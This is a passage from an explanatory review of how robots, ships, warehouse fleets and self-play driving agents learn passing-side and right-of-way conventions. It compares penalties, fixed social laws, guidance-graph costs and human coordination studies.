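*SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator choose which side the robot yields to, along with other features such as how closely it passes people. The planner adapts without retraining, which would suit a manufacturer that sells the same robot in countries with different conventions.

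### Ships and the rules of the sea

Under the international collision regulations (COLREGs), two powered ships meeting head-on must both turn to starboard (right). In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) trained simulated ships with a penalty for breaking this rule and two others, on crossing and overtaking. They also measured compliance in more detail than most work on robots does.

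Müller and colleagues trained a baseline ship on random encounters with one other vessel. They trained other ships on encounters that a search program had designed to make the ship in training break the rules while the other vessel kept to its own rules. They tried three search methods and tested every policy on 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 adversarial ones. The ranges below cover the three methods.

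| Test scenarios | Measure | Trained on random encounters | Trained on adversarial encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| Random | complied, all scenarios | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Random | a rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Random | complied when a rule applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Adversarial | complied, all scenarios | 57.6% | 86.7–86.8% |
| Adversarial | complied when a rule applied | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

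The baseline's 95.7% score overstates how well it followed the rules, because no rule applied in 79% of its random scenarios. A ship that broke the rules at every opportunity would still have scored 79%. When a rule did apply, the baseline broke it more than one time in five, and almost two times in three in the adversarial scenarios. The penalty applied throughout training, but random training produced too few of the situations in which it mattered.

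Adversarial training improved compliance but made the ships much less likely to reach their goals, which they did in fewer than half of the random scenarios. Müller and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between following the rules and reaching the goal, and show the ships making larger evasive manoeuvres. The adversarial test somewhat favours these ships, because its scenarios came from the pools that the search program had built for their training. Every ship trained with the penalty, so this study doesn't measure the penalty's effect either.

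*IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports* (2026) takes a looser approach for congested harbours. Its reward gives continuous guidance based on the regulations, without explicit rules for manoeuvres, and emphasises lateral separation in head-on encounters. Two ships can be well separated whichever side they pass on, so an evaluation of such a system should still count how often ships pass on each side.

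### Checks for judging such a system

1. Look for a comparison policy that differs only in having no side penalty. A policy trained for the opposite side is even more useful, because a side preference that arose by chance cannot explain success on both sides.
2. Check how many encounters actually called for the rule, and calculate compliance from those alone.
3. Measure the side independently of the training penalty, for example by recording which side each agent is on when the two draw level.
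4. Read compliance together with arrivals, collisions and travel time, not with total reward.
5. Find out what happened to failed runs. In Qin and colleagues' passing test, the rule-based robots timed out in 44.3% of runs, and the compliance score covers only the successful ones.
6. Test off-centre starts and groups as well as symmetrical pairs, and have a program search for encounters that make the policy fail.
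7. Decide in advance who is responsible for a violation. In *NormGym* (2026), a simulated grid world for testing whether agents follow norms, agents can push each other, and a move that another agent forced never counts as a violation. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) similarly gives its robot a smaller penalty for contacts that were not entirely its fault.
8. Compare the size of the penalty with what an agent could gain by breaking the rule. *NormGym* charges 20 for a violation when each goal is worth 10 and an agent can save at most 10 in step costs, so breaking the norm never pays if a compliant path reaches the same goals.
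9. Ask people how they experience the robot. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) argues that researchers must assess comfort explicitly, because ordinary navigation measures are not a substitute for it.
10. Check that the trained side is the one people expect in that setting. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025), an online survey about a slow self-driving cart, participants answering as pedestrians preferred the cart on the left of a corridor when everyone was walking the same way. A cart trained to keep right everywhere would comply perfectly and still be on the side they liked less.

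## Choosing between a bonus and a fixed rule

A passing bonus makes one side more attractive but still lets an agent pass on the other. A fixed rule removes that choice, so the agent can't break the convention to take a shorter route, and it follows the rule whatever it expects its partner to do.

Suppose a fixed rule allows each agent on the hallway grid to enter the third column, where the two pass, only in its own right-hand row. Each agent still has four legal six-step routes. For example, A can step down on its first or second move and back up on its fifth or sixth. None of the 16 pairs of routes leads to a collision. The rule closes the middle cell of the third column. Separate planners with a passing bonus collided there in about 30% of rounds when they broke ties at random.

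The rule is less useful when circumstances change. It makes an agent alone in the hallway take six steps instead of four. If a parked trolley blocks the bottom cell of the third column, A has no legal route and never arrives. With a bonus of 1 and no rule, a joint planner would send A along the middle row, and the value of the plan would fall only from 17.28 to 16.38.

### Social laws for robots

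Shoham and Tennenholtz call such restrictions social laws in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992). Their longer paper, *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995), works out traffic laws for robots. One example is a plan to put about 100 robots in a Stanford building, each programmed by a different member of the department. No programmer could plan for every encounter, and robots that negotiated each conflict as it arose might do little else. If every robot keeps to the right of its path, there are no head-on conflicts to negotiate. Each programmer gives up plans that use the left but can count on the other robots to keep right too.

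The best law depends on what the robots can sense. Shoham and Tennenholtz consider robots that keep receiving new destinations on an *n* by *n* grid.

| What robots can sense | Law | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | all robots move constantly round one circuit through every cell | no collisions, and any goal within about *n*² steps |
| robots in neighbouring cells | one-way roads around square blocks, with rules for junctions and for movement inside blocks | no collisions, and a plan that takes about *t* + 2*n* steps for a trip of *t* steps on an empty grid |

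Robots that follow the circuit don't need to plan a route, but they can take a long time to reach their goals. On a 10 by 10 grid, a robot whose goal is the cell just behind it has to travel 99 steps.

Under the law for robots with sensors, neighbouring roads run in opposite directions, and the robot that reaches a junction first goes first. A robot can make only a few turns on the roads before it enters a block. Inside the block it follows a set pattern with long waits, so that no robot catches up with another. A trip of *n* steps takes about three times as long as on an empty grid, mostly because of the waits. If the first move after a stop takes only 1.5 times as long as a normal move, the designer can drop the long waits, and trips take about 1.5 times as long as on an empty grid.

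These guarantees assume that the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of *n*, and that every robot obeys. Shoham and Tennenholtz leave open what happens if some robots disobey.

They also ask how to find laws automatically. They call a law useful if every agent still has a plan for getting from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents legally do. A stricter law makes other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions to plan with. Finding a useful law is NP-hard in general, as is finding the cheapest promises for a set of outcomes, but the designer only has to find the law once, before the robots start.

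Several laws may be useful, and Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, propose choosing one with as few constraints as possible, so that agents can adapt when their goals or abilities change. The hallway rule above is not minimal, because it closes two cells of the third column to each agent, four in all, when three are enough. If A may use only the bottom row, B can safely use either of the other two. If the rule closed fewer than three cells, the agents would share a permitted row and could meet there.

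### Norms that a planner generates

A planning program can also write a rule for a single encounter. In *You Can Go First*, Sreedharan, Hopkins and Meneguzzi (2026) do this for two agents with unequal rights, such as a human and a robot who share a kitchen. The rule gives the human some extra goals and the robot an exact plan. In their example, the robot can use either of two ovens but needs a particular utensil. Under one possible rule, the human leaves that utensil free and the robot uses the oven the human doesn't need.

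The norm has to meet two conditions:

1. The human can achieve all the goals with a plan no longer than the best plan for the human's original goals.
2. None of the human's best plans for the original and extra goals conflicts with the robot's plan.

Sreedharan and colleagues search for such norms in two ways. The first is a contest in which a leader proposes a norm and a follower looks for a human plan that defeats it. The second treats the human's choices as unpredictable events and looks for a robot policy that succeeds whatever happens. In tests on standard planning problems, the second method solved every block-stacking case, including some on which the contest method performed poorly or failed, but the contest method did better on some transport problems. Both methods are guaranteed to find a norm if one exists within the limit on the robot's plan length.

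Suppose B is a person in the hallway, A is a robot, and they no longer have to arrive together. B's only shortest route is straight along the middle row, so the norm needs no extra goals for B. The robot steps down at once, walks along the bottom row and steps up at the end. B loses no time, whereas keeping right would add two steps to B's route.

However, the designer must know where B is going. If B were heading for a door in the bottom row, the robot's plan could put the robot in B's way. Sreedharan and colleagues leave cases where the goal is only partly known to future work. A general rule or bonus for keeping right works without this knowledge, so it is more practical in a corridor full of strangers.

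### How travel costs create lanes

Warehouse robot fleets provide the most direct comparison between changing rewards and removing actions. Each robot receives a new destination as soon as it reaches its current one, and the operator wants high throughput, the average number of destinations the fleet reaches per time step. The fleet's planners minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, but a higher cost for travelling one way along an aisle works like a penalty for using the wrong side.

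In 2015, Cohen, Uras and Koenig proposed highways, which are sets of preferred directions of travel that cost less than the alternatives. *Guidance Graph Optimization for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a move along a highway costs 1 and any other move costs a larger number *c*.

This can be enough to turn aisles into lanes. Suppose two aisles run side by side. Travelling east costs 1 per step in the north aisle and *c* in the south aisle, and travelling west costs the reverse. A robot in the south aisle has to go *t* steps east. Staying there costs *ct*. Crossing to the north aisle and back adds two steps, so at a cost of 1 per sideways step that route costs *t* + 2. The robot changes aisles if

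*t* > 2/(*c* − 1).

At *c* = 1.5, a robot changes aisles for trips of more than four steps. If most trips are longer than that, nearly all eastbound robots use the north aisle and nearly all westbound ones the south aisle. A robot on a shorter trip still drives against the traffic and can meet another robot head-on.

A common hand-made pattern, called crisscross, alternates the preferred direction from one row or column to the next. It speeds up planning but does not always improve throughput. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues therefore let a program choose the costs. Their guidance graph is a map in which each direction of travel along each edge has its own cost, and so does waiting at each location. The program repeats four steps:

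1. Draw a batch of cost settings from a probability distribution.
2. Simulate the fleet with each setting and measure throughput.
3. Shift the distribution towards the settings that did best.
4. Draw a new batch.

Only the ratios between the graph's edge weights affect a robot's choice of route, because doubling every edge weight leaves the route with the lowest total weight the same. For larger maps, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues trained a small neural network to adjust the edge weights based on simulated traffic. Their guidance graphs improved the throughput of three planners on eight maps, and the neural network could handle up to 3,000 robots.

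### Adding one-way edges

Zhang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of Edge Directions and Weights for Mixed Guidance Graphs*, point out that robots will still use an edge weighted to discourage them if it shortens the whole trip enough. If two robots meet head-on on such an edge, at least one must make a detour, which takes longer if it has to stop and turn. The researchers therefore allow some edges to be strictly one-way. Too many one-way edges force robots into long detours, so a mixed guidance graph can combine one-way edges, two-way edges and weights.

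A program that closes directions at random could make some places unreachable. Zhang, Bhatt and colleagues always keep both directions open on a bridge, an edge whose removal would split the map in two, such as the only corridor between two halves of a building. A repair program also reverses one-way edges until robots can get from any location to any other.

They tested the graphs with two planners. RHCR searches for collision-free paths a few steps ahead, while PIBT moves robots one step at a time and resolves conflicts by fixed priority rules. Soft guidance changes only the edge weights. Strict guidance makes every edge except bridges one-way and leaves all weights equal. The table gives throughput for the best soft, strict and mixed guidance on each map, averaged over up to 50 simulations with 200 to 1,500 robots.

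| Planner | Map | No guidance | Soft | Strict | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHCR | random obstacles | congested | **4.93** | 4.08 | 4.20 |
| RHCR | warehouse | congested | 4.75 | 3.64 | **5.11** |
| RHCR | empty floor | congested | **20.81** | 16.56 | 20.73 |
| PIBT | random obstacles | 1.65 | 3.00 | 3.56 | **3.80** |
| PIBT | warehouse | 2.04 | 4.08 | 4.07 | **4.42** |
| PIBT | empty floor | 6.35 | **19.39** | 14.49 | 18.51 |
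| PIBT | rooms | 1.08 | 1.36 | 1.47 | **1.54** |
| PIBT | den312d (a benchmark map) | 1.09 | 2.11 | 2.15 | **2.47** |

Mixed guidance did best in five of the eight cases, soft guidance in three and strict guidance in none. With PIBT, mixed guidance beat soft guidance by 27% among random obstacles, but lost to it by about 5% on the empty floor, where robots have room to go around each other. Zhang, Bhatt and colleagues suggest that one-way edges help PIBT more than RHCR because they keep PIBT's robots from taking poor detours. RHCR plans each robot's path optimally and is less likely to send it along an edge that the guidance discourages, so soft guidance alone is usually enough.

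The RHCR figures count only simulations that finished without congestion. Among random obstacles, 94% of runs with the best soft guidance did so, compared with 100% with the best mixed guidance, so soft guidance's lead there is slightly less certain than it appears.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to strict guidance. The program tried 5,000 candidates when choosing the one-way directions, but 20,000 for each soft or mixed graph. Most of the best soft graphs also had some help from strict rules, because they came from a network that had been given traffic data from a one-way map.

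Performance also depends heavily on which edges are one-way. A strict version of the crisscross pattern gave PIBT a throughput of 1.04 in the rooms, slightly worse than no guidance. With RHCR, the same pattern congested every run on two of the three maps and 96% of runs on the third. On the warehouse map with PIBT, adding tuned costs to a fully one-way graph did not improve throughput (4.04 with them, 4.07 without). The graph that reached 4.42 had only about 70% of its edges one-way.

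In all these tests, a single program controls every robot, so no robot breaks the rules. The results are good evidence about how much freedom to leave such a fleet, but they don't show how a bonus or a fixed rule would work among robots from different makers.

### A cost increase of at most 10%

Soft guidance can also be very gentle. *Stigmergic Graph Memory* (Dutta and Kim, 2026) adds at most 10% to the weight of edges where robots have recently met delays, blockages or oncoming traffic, and the increase fades with time. A route of *t* steps therefore never weighs more than 1.1*t*, so a robot choosing the route with the lowest total weight never accepts one more than 10% longer than the shortest. In the example with two aisles, it would consider the two-step detour only on trips of at least 20 steps.

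The complete system raised throughput by 20.5–36.7% over two earlier methods for assigning deliveries, but the travel costs contributed almost nothing to this gain. The system also uses recent traffic to choose where robots pick up and deliver goods. The fleet completed an average of 6,395 tasks with that part alone and 6,394 when Dutta and Kim added the travel costs. In a separate test, adding only the travel costs to an earlier method changed throughput by −0.1 ± 2.1%, and adding a fixed highway changed it by −1.4 ± 2.5%.

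The costs did reduce blocked moves by 11.5% and planning time by 9.1%. They also could not make any destination unreachable, because no edges were closed. A designer who wants a dependable lane will probably need a larger difference in cost. However, this system differs from Zhang, Bhatt and colleagues' in too many other ways to attribute the unchanged throughput to the 10% cap.

### What a reward cannot express

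Suppose a designer is happy for a robot to pass on either side, as long as it always uses the same one. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express this preference unless the state records which side the robot used before.

To see why, suppose a robot passes someone in corridor 1 and later someone else in corridor 2. Its choice in one corridor does not affect what happens in the other. Let *u*₁(right) be the discounted reward it earns in corridor 1 by keeping right, and define *u*₁(left), *u*₂(right) and *u*₂(left) in the same way.

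| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| always right | *u*₁(right) + *u*₂(right) |
| always left | *u*₁(left) + *u*₂(left) |
| right, then left | *u*₁(right) + *u*₂(left) |
| left, then right | *u*₁(left) + *u*₂(right) |

The last two totals contain the same four terms as the first two, so both pairs have the same sum. If "always right" and "always left" both earn the maximum *V*, the two mixed policies earn 2*V* between them. Neither can earn more than *V*, so each earns exactly *V*. Any reward that makes both constant policies optimal therefore makes the mixed policies optimal too. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, apply the same argument to the instruction to always go in the same direction.

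In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues study such limits in general. One of their definitions of a task is a set of acceptable policies, and they prove that no suitable reward exists for some of these sets. One of their examples, which *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) restates, accepts only the policies that choose different actions in two states. Swapping the action names in one state turns this into the passing example.

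Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, under which acceptable policies may earn different amounts as long as they all earn more than every unacceptable one. A reward can express some tasks only under this requirement. For example, if a robot must keep right in at least one of the two corridors, a reward of 1 for each pass on the right gives the three acceptable policies 2, 1 and 1, and gives "always left" 0. It doesn't help with "always the same side", because the two acceptable policies together earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones, so they can't each earn more than both of those. Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm for finding a suitable reward or establishing that none exists, so designers can check a small problem before training.

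A fixed rule that removes actions state by state has the same limitation. To permit both constant policies, it must allow both sides in each corridor, which also permits policies that mix sides across corridors. This example therefore gives no reason to prefer rules to rewards.

The simplest solution is to specify a side. Skalse and Abate note that an ordinary reward can make any fixed policy that does not choose at random optimal, so "always keep right" is easy to express.

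The other solution is to add information to the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) stresses that Abel and colleagues' results concern rewards defined on the same states as the environment. If the state also records the last side the robot used, the designer can give a reward of 0.1 for using it again. "Always right" and "always left" then receive the same reward, and a robot misses this reward each time it switches sides. With several robots, however, the records may differ, and each robot then has a reason to keep to its own side. A record shared by the whole fleet avoids this, but whoever makes the first entry in effect chooses the side for every robot.

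Rules have an advantage when the convention must take strict priority over speed. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from degenerate cases, no single reward ranks all policies first by one goal and only then by another. The same is true of a task such as "keep wrong-side passes below a set limit, then be as fast as possible". On the hallway grid, a large enough penalty still makes the intended policy the best one, so this limitation matters little. It matters more for robots that learn in complex environments, because they rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

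### Duties that arise after a breach

Some duties apply only after an agent has broken another one. For example, a robot should keep right, but if it is on the left when someone approaches, it should stop and let them pass. Logicians call this second duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. A fixed rule may omit it, because a designer who has removed every move to the left may see no need to say what a robot should do there. The robot can still end up on the left if someone pushes it or its sensors fail.

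Two penalties can build this duty into the reward. For example, a robot could lose 1 for being on the left in an encounter and another 0.5 if it keeps moving.

| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| keeps right | 0 |
| is on the left and stops | −1 |
| is on the left and keeps moving | −1.5 |

The order is correct as long as the time lost by stopping lowers the reward by less than 0.5. The designer should not add a positive reward for stopping. A reward of 1.2 would bring the total for "on the left and stops" to 0.2, and the robot would go to the left in order to stop there. Both penalties could instead go into the separate, higher-priority reward of *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, where the reward lost by waiting could not outweigh them.

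A fixed rule can also include the second duty, because it can forbid different actions in different states. When the robot is on the left near another agent, the rule could forbid everything except waiting. But if two robots are both on the left, both must wait and neither ever leaves. The rule then needs another clause, such as one that lets the robot with the lower serial number go first. With penalties, each robot can accept the loss of 0.5 and keep moving.

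Both methods can treat the second duty as an ordinary condition on the state if the breach is visible, as a robot's position is. But if a robot must give way today because it blocked someone yesterday, its current position doesn't show the breach, so the state needs to include a record of it.

### Using a rule and a bonus together

A designer can close the places where collisions are most likely and use a bonus to choose between the remaining routes. On the hallway grid, it is enough to close the middle cell of the third column to both agents and keep the passing bonus of 1. The best plan is still for both agents to keep right, with the same value of 17.28. Two agents following this plan can no longer collide through bad timing, because both kinds of timing collision happened in the closed cell.

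With the parked trolley, this combination does better than the stricter rule but worse than the bonus alone. The trolley blocks the bottom cell of the third column and the rule closes the middle one, so both agents have to use the top cell. They can still arrive, but they must take turns, and the shortest plan takes nine steps instead of six. The designer can avoid this delay by lifting the rule whenever an obstacle blocks one of the outer cells. An agent alone in the hallway still has to go round the closed cell, unless the rule applies only when the agents can detect each other.

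The choice between a rule, a bonus and a combination depends mostly on how well the designer knows the setting.

| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong-side pass is dangerous and all robots obey | fixed rule | no detour, however long, can justify breaking it |
| Several programmers share a building and can agree on a law | fixed rule | nobody needs to know the others' rewards |
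| Obstacles move or robots often start off-centre | bonus | robots can still arrive when the right-hand side is blocked or too far away |
| Robots plan well ahead and have plenty of space | bonus | costs alone can separate the traffic |
| Robots react one step at a time in narrow aisles | rule and bonus | one-way edges prevent head-on meetings, and costs spread the traffic |
| A narrow corridor is the only link between two areas | bonus, with a rule for who waits | a one-way rule would cut one area off |

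If the designer is unsure, a bonus is the safer first choice in simulation, where collisions do little harm and the designer can check the log to see how often agents find a reason to use the other side. If agents almost never have a good reason, the designer can replace the bonus with a fixed rule and lose little.

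## Dealing with partners who follow another convention or none

A passing bonus coordinates only the agents that share it. In the two-by-two game, an agent that always keeps right blocks every partner that always keeps left and about half of the partners that choose at random. If the designer knows which side the partners use, rewarding that side solves the problem. Often nobody knows in advance, so the agent has to work out the convention from what it sees.

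### Inferring a convention from past encounters

Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward, and inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Ho and colleagues apply the inverse method to a pair of agents. They treat the two as if one planner had controlled both, and look for the norm term that this planner most probably had.

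1. Record the joint history, meaning where both agents were at each step and what both did.
2. List the candidate norm terms. There are six features, which state for each agent whether it is above, level with or below its goal's row. Each feature can have a weight of −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3⁶ = 729 candidates.
3. For each candidate, work out how a joint planner with that norm term would act, and how probable that makes the history.
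4. Adopt the most probable candidate, and plan the next round on the assumption that the partner has adopted it too.

Suppose A has passed along the bottom row and B along the top. The table compares three of the candidates, ignoring timing and assuming that each picks at random among the row combinations it rates best.

| Candidate norm term | Combinations it rates best | Probability of one such round | Probability of three in a row |
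|---|---|---|---|
| no weights | all 6 successes | 1/6 | 1/216 |
| reward for A in the bottom row | 2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| reward for A in the bottom row and B in the top row | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If all three candidates start out equally probable, a single round makes the last one twice as probable as the second and six times as probable as the first. Both agents saw the same round, so both reach the same conclusion and repeat the pattern. A lucky success therefore becomes a convention almost at once. Best responders with the same history would each have had two equally good replies and might have switched.

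The method assumes that both agents follow the same norm, an assumption that fails when partners come from places with different conventions. If A keeps to its right and B to its left, both take the bottom row and collide. No joint planner would choose that, so none of the 729 candidates explains it well. With strangers, it makes more sense to infer each agent's side separately and to assume a shared norm only once those sides match. Ho and colleagues leave open what happens when agents describe the situation with different features.

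### How people behaved in the hallway and the courtyard

For the hallway experiment, Ho and colleagues recruited 50 people online and paid each a 10-cent bonus whenever both members of a pair reached their goals together. They lost one pair to missing data and excluded another that succeeded in at most half of its rounds, which left 23 pairs to compare with the simulated pairs.

| Measure | Pairs of people | Against norm learners | Against best responders |
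|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which both arrived together | 17.5 of 20 | no significant difference (*p* = 0.07) | more |
| Rounds with a collision | | more | fewer |
| Rounds in which an agent changed rows | 14% | no significant difference (*p* = 0.51) | far fewer |
| Variety of row combinations (entropy) | 0.68 | more varied (0.34) | less varied (1.34) |

People were closer to the norm learners on most of these measures, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The simulated best responders chose at random when two rows were equally good. A best responder that repeated its last row in a tie would keep any successful combination forever, and would change rows as seldom as people do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that future studies will have to rule this out. The simulated agents also learned only between rounds, so two best responders on a collision course could keep colliding until the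 round ended, which people would not do. Finally, with only 23 pairs, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two groups behaved the same way.

Ho and colleagues set aside one pair, which is reasonable in a study of how successful pairs coordinate, but a robot in a corridor will also meet people who never settle on a convention.

In the courtyard experiment, players carried their habits over to a new layout and seemed to define their side by landmarks, not by the other agent. This creates a problem for a bonus for keeping to one's own right. Suppose a robot and a person have passed each other in the hallway many times, each keeping to their own right, with the robot in the bottom row and the person in the top. One day they swap ends. The robot's right-hand row is now the top one, so the bonus leads it there. If the person has learned their side by a landmark, as "I take the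 top row", they go there too and the two collide. A person who had learned "keep right" would have moved to the bottom row and passed.

The courtyard result does not show which of these things people would do, because none of the three sets of features that Ho and colleagues compared defined a side by the direction of travel. It does suggest that a partner's past rows are poor evidence for "keeps right" until the robot has seen that partner walk in both directions, because until then they fit "walks by the window" equally well.

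### Precedent and fresh reasoning

A partner with a settled habit may still abandon it when the situation changes. *The trade-off between rule-based thinking and mutual benefit in tacit coordination* (Le Pargneux, Levine and colleagues, 2025) reports a real-time coordination game that 252 people played for money, averaging 90 choices each. Players could follow precedent or work out what would be best for both players this time. A model that combined the two explained their choices better than the alternatives. A robot that expects people to repeat their past choices will therefore be right most often when the situation has not changed. If someone has parked a trolley on the right, the robot should expect people to go left, however often they have kept right before.

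Yu and Thompson (2024), in *People balance joint reward, fairness and complexity to develop social norms*, studied how pairs arrive at a norm. In each of 12 rounds, two players who could not talk each chose one of four parking spots, two orange and two purple. Players who chose different spots of the same colour got a discount, and players who chose the same spot paid heavily. The orange spots always cost 10 each after the discount, while the purple prices varied between conditions.

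| Condition | Pairs | Purple prices after discount | Total for the pair, orange or purple | Gap between the players on purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 51 | 8 and 13 | 20 or 21 | 5 |
| Unavoidable compromise | 51 | 1 and 13 | 20 or 14 | 12 |
| Fairness against complexity | 42 | 8 and 1 | 20 or 9 | 7 |

In the first condition, orange was both cheaper and fairer, and nearly all pairs settled on it, with each player keeping the same spot. In the second, purple was cheaper in total but very unequal. Orange was still the most common choice, but more pairs failed to form any norm. In the third, purple was less unequal, and many more pairs settled on it. Taking turns on purple would have been both cheap and fair in the last two conditions, but few pairs did it, perhaps because it is harder to think of or to keep up without talking.

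Yu and Thompson explain this with a model in which people weigh a plan's total reward, its fairness and its complexity, where complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates the plan. They fixed the weight of complexity at 0.33 in advance, and the best fit gave total reward a weight of 1.43 and fairness a weight of 0.22. The model does not describe how players learn from each other during the game, and it fitted the data worst in the second condition, where coordination was hardest.

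Passing in an ordinary corridor resembles the easy condition, except that it has two equally good plans. "Always keep right" and "always keep left" take equally little effort and are equally fair and simple. Problems are more likely where the layout favours one walker, for example where keeping right gives the robot a short path and the person a long one. Some people will expect the quickest arrangement and others the usual one. A designer should test the robot in such places and expect more blocked encounters, even among people who share a convention.

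### Agents trained with copies of themselves

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself, so they all learn the same convention, but agents trained elsewhere may not share it. Two developers' agents can therefore learn to pass on opposite sides, like the separately trained groups described earlier.

Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that an agent meant to work with strangers should not rely on arbitrary choices such as which side to pass on. Their method trains an agent with copies of itself that have been transformed by a random symmetry of the game. For passing, the symmetry is a mirror image, which swaps left and right. An agent that always keeps right gets past an ordinary copy but blocks a mirrored one, so it succeeds half the time. An agent that always keeps left or tosses a coin does equally well, so training no longer rewards an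 agent for picking a side that only its own copies share.

In games where agents can do well without choosing arbitrarily between equivalent options, this method pushes them towards plans that a stranger could also arrive at. Hu and colleagues tested it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and found that the resulting agents could play with other programs and with people. The two-by-two passing game has no such plan, because its two sides are equivalent. A shared bonus for keeping right breaks that symmetry and makes "both keep right" the single best joint policy. Two developers who have never met can then train agents to keep to the same side, provided that they use the same bonus.

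Other-play also leaves some ties unbroken, as Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) show in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Suppose two agents chose sides at random, happened to pass, and must now pass again. They will succeed if both repeat their side or both swap. Exchanging left and right leaves each plan unchanged, so other-play rates them equally, but an agent that repeats will block one that swaps. Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule and prove that the result is optimal for the problem as they formalise it. They conclude, however, that the formal problem fails to capture the original aim, which was to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking. People would presumably repeat their side, but predicting this requires knowledge of people that can't be derived from the game's symmetries.

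A more direct remedy is to show the learner examples of the existing convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, combined self-play with a set of observed examples. According to *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), this helps because the examples enlarge the set of starting points from which self-play reaches the existing convention. A bonus has a similar effect because it lowers the tipping point. In the two-by-two game without a bonus, learners that start out expecting 45% of partners to keep right will drift to the left. A bonus of 0.2 lowers the tipping point from 50% to 40%, so they drift to the right. A few examples of people keeping right could instead raise their starting estimate above 50%.

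### Self-play drivers among human drivers

The largest recent tests are in driving. Drivers have to reach their own destinations while fitting in with everyone else. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. A policy that maximises reward may be unpredictable to the people around it.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human data it takes to make a self-play policy follow human conventions. Their simulated drivers received 1 for reaching a destination, lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and received nothing else. The researchers point out that this reward does not rule out driving in reverse or on the wrong side. They first trained a small network to imitate human drivers, then trained the self-play policy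 with a penalty for deviating from that network's behaviour. The penalty is similar to the passing bonus, but it is based on recorded behaviour, so nobody has to specify a side.

The policies were tested by putting one controlled car into 10,000 recorded traffic scenes in which every other road user repeated its recorded movements. At-fault collisions are those the controlled car caused.

| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
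|---|---|---|
| none | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and sixty times as much data brought no clear further gain. The remaining collisions were also milder: 2% involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% without the human data. However, Cornelisse and colleagues also report that the cars left the road about twice as often with the human data.

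Only part of this is evidence about conventions. The policy without human data drove very fast and threaded through narrow gaps. It finished its trips in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the policy with the data. Its position differed from the human driver's by 13.3 metres along the road but only 2.4 metres across it. Much of the gain from the human data therefore seems to come from driving at a human pace, and less from choosing the same side as human drivers. The recorded drivers also could not react, so they neither gave way to the controlled car nor took advantage of its caution.

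The effect of changing sides is easier to see when a driving policy moves between countries. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers on recordings from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and tested them on the streets of Boston. In one scene, a car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on within four seconds. Overall, the cars failed to reach their goals in 63.3% of cases. The researchers then had the policy practise with copies of itself on a map of Boston, penalising it for departing from the original policy and using no recordings of Boston drivers. Failures fell to 13.6%, and those involving a collision fell from 11.2% to 2.6%.

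The map was enough because it includes the direction of traffic, so a car that keeps to the wrong side soon meets others coming at it. But in most of the original failures, the cars ran out of time or left the road rather than colliding. These categories do not show how many failures came from driving on the wrong side, which can also take a car off the road, as it did in the scene above. Wang and colleagues' main tests also used the same policy for every car, so they measure whether the cars suit the streets and each other more than whether they suit Boston's drivers. Wang and colleagues say that local driving culture is hard to capture from a map. A map would be even less help in corridors, since few of them have lanes.

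### Who goes first

Conventions also determine who waits. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* studies this in a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle whose paths cross. The game does not cover which side each takes, but an agent that cannot predict which side its partner will take needs a good way to decide who goes first.

In the game, 96 participants played 3,456 interactions with one another. Each player started with 50 points, lost points while speeding up or slowing down, and gained 50 for crossing first. A collision left the vehicle with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150. The researchers compared good interactions with bad ones and derived three principles.

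- **Outcome predictability.** It becomes clear early on who will cross first. The measure is the entropy of a forecast with three outcomes: pedestrian first, vehicle first, or collision.
- **Value alignment.** One player claims priority and the other yields. Each player gets an angle, from 0° for caring only about its own progress to 90° for caring only about the other's, and the two angles should add up to about 90°.
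- **Advantage awareness.** The player who is closer, faster or has less to lose tends to go first, and both players recognise this.

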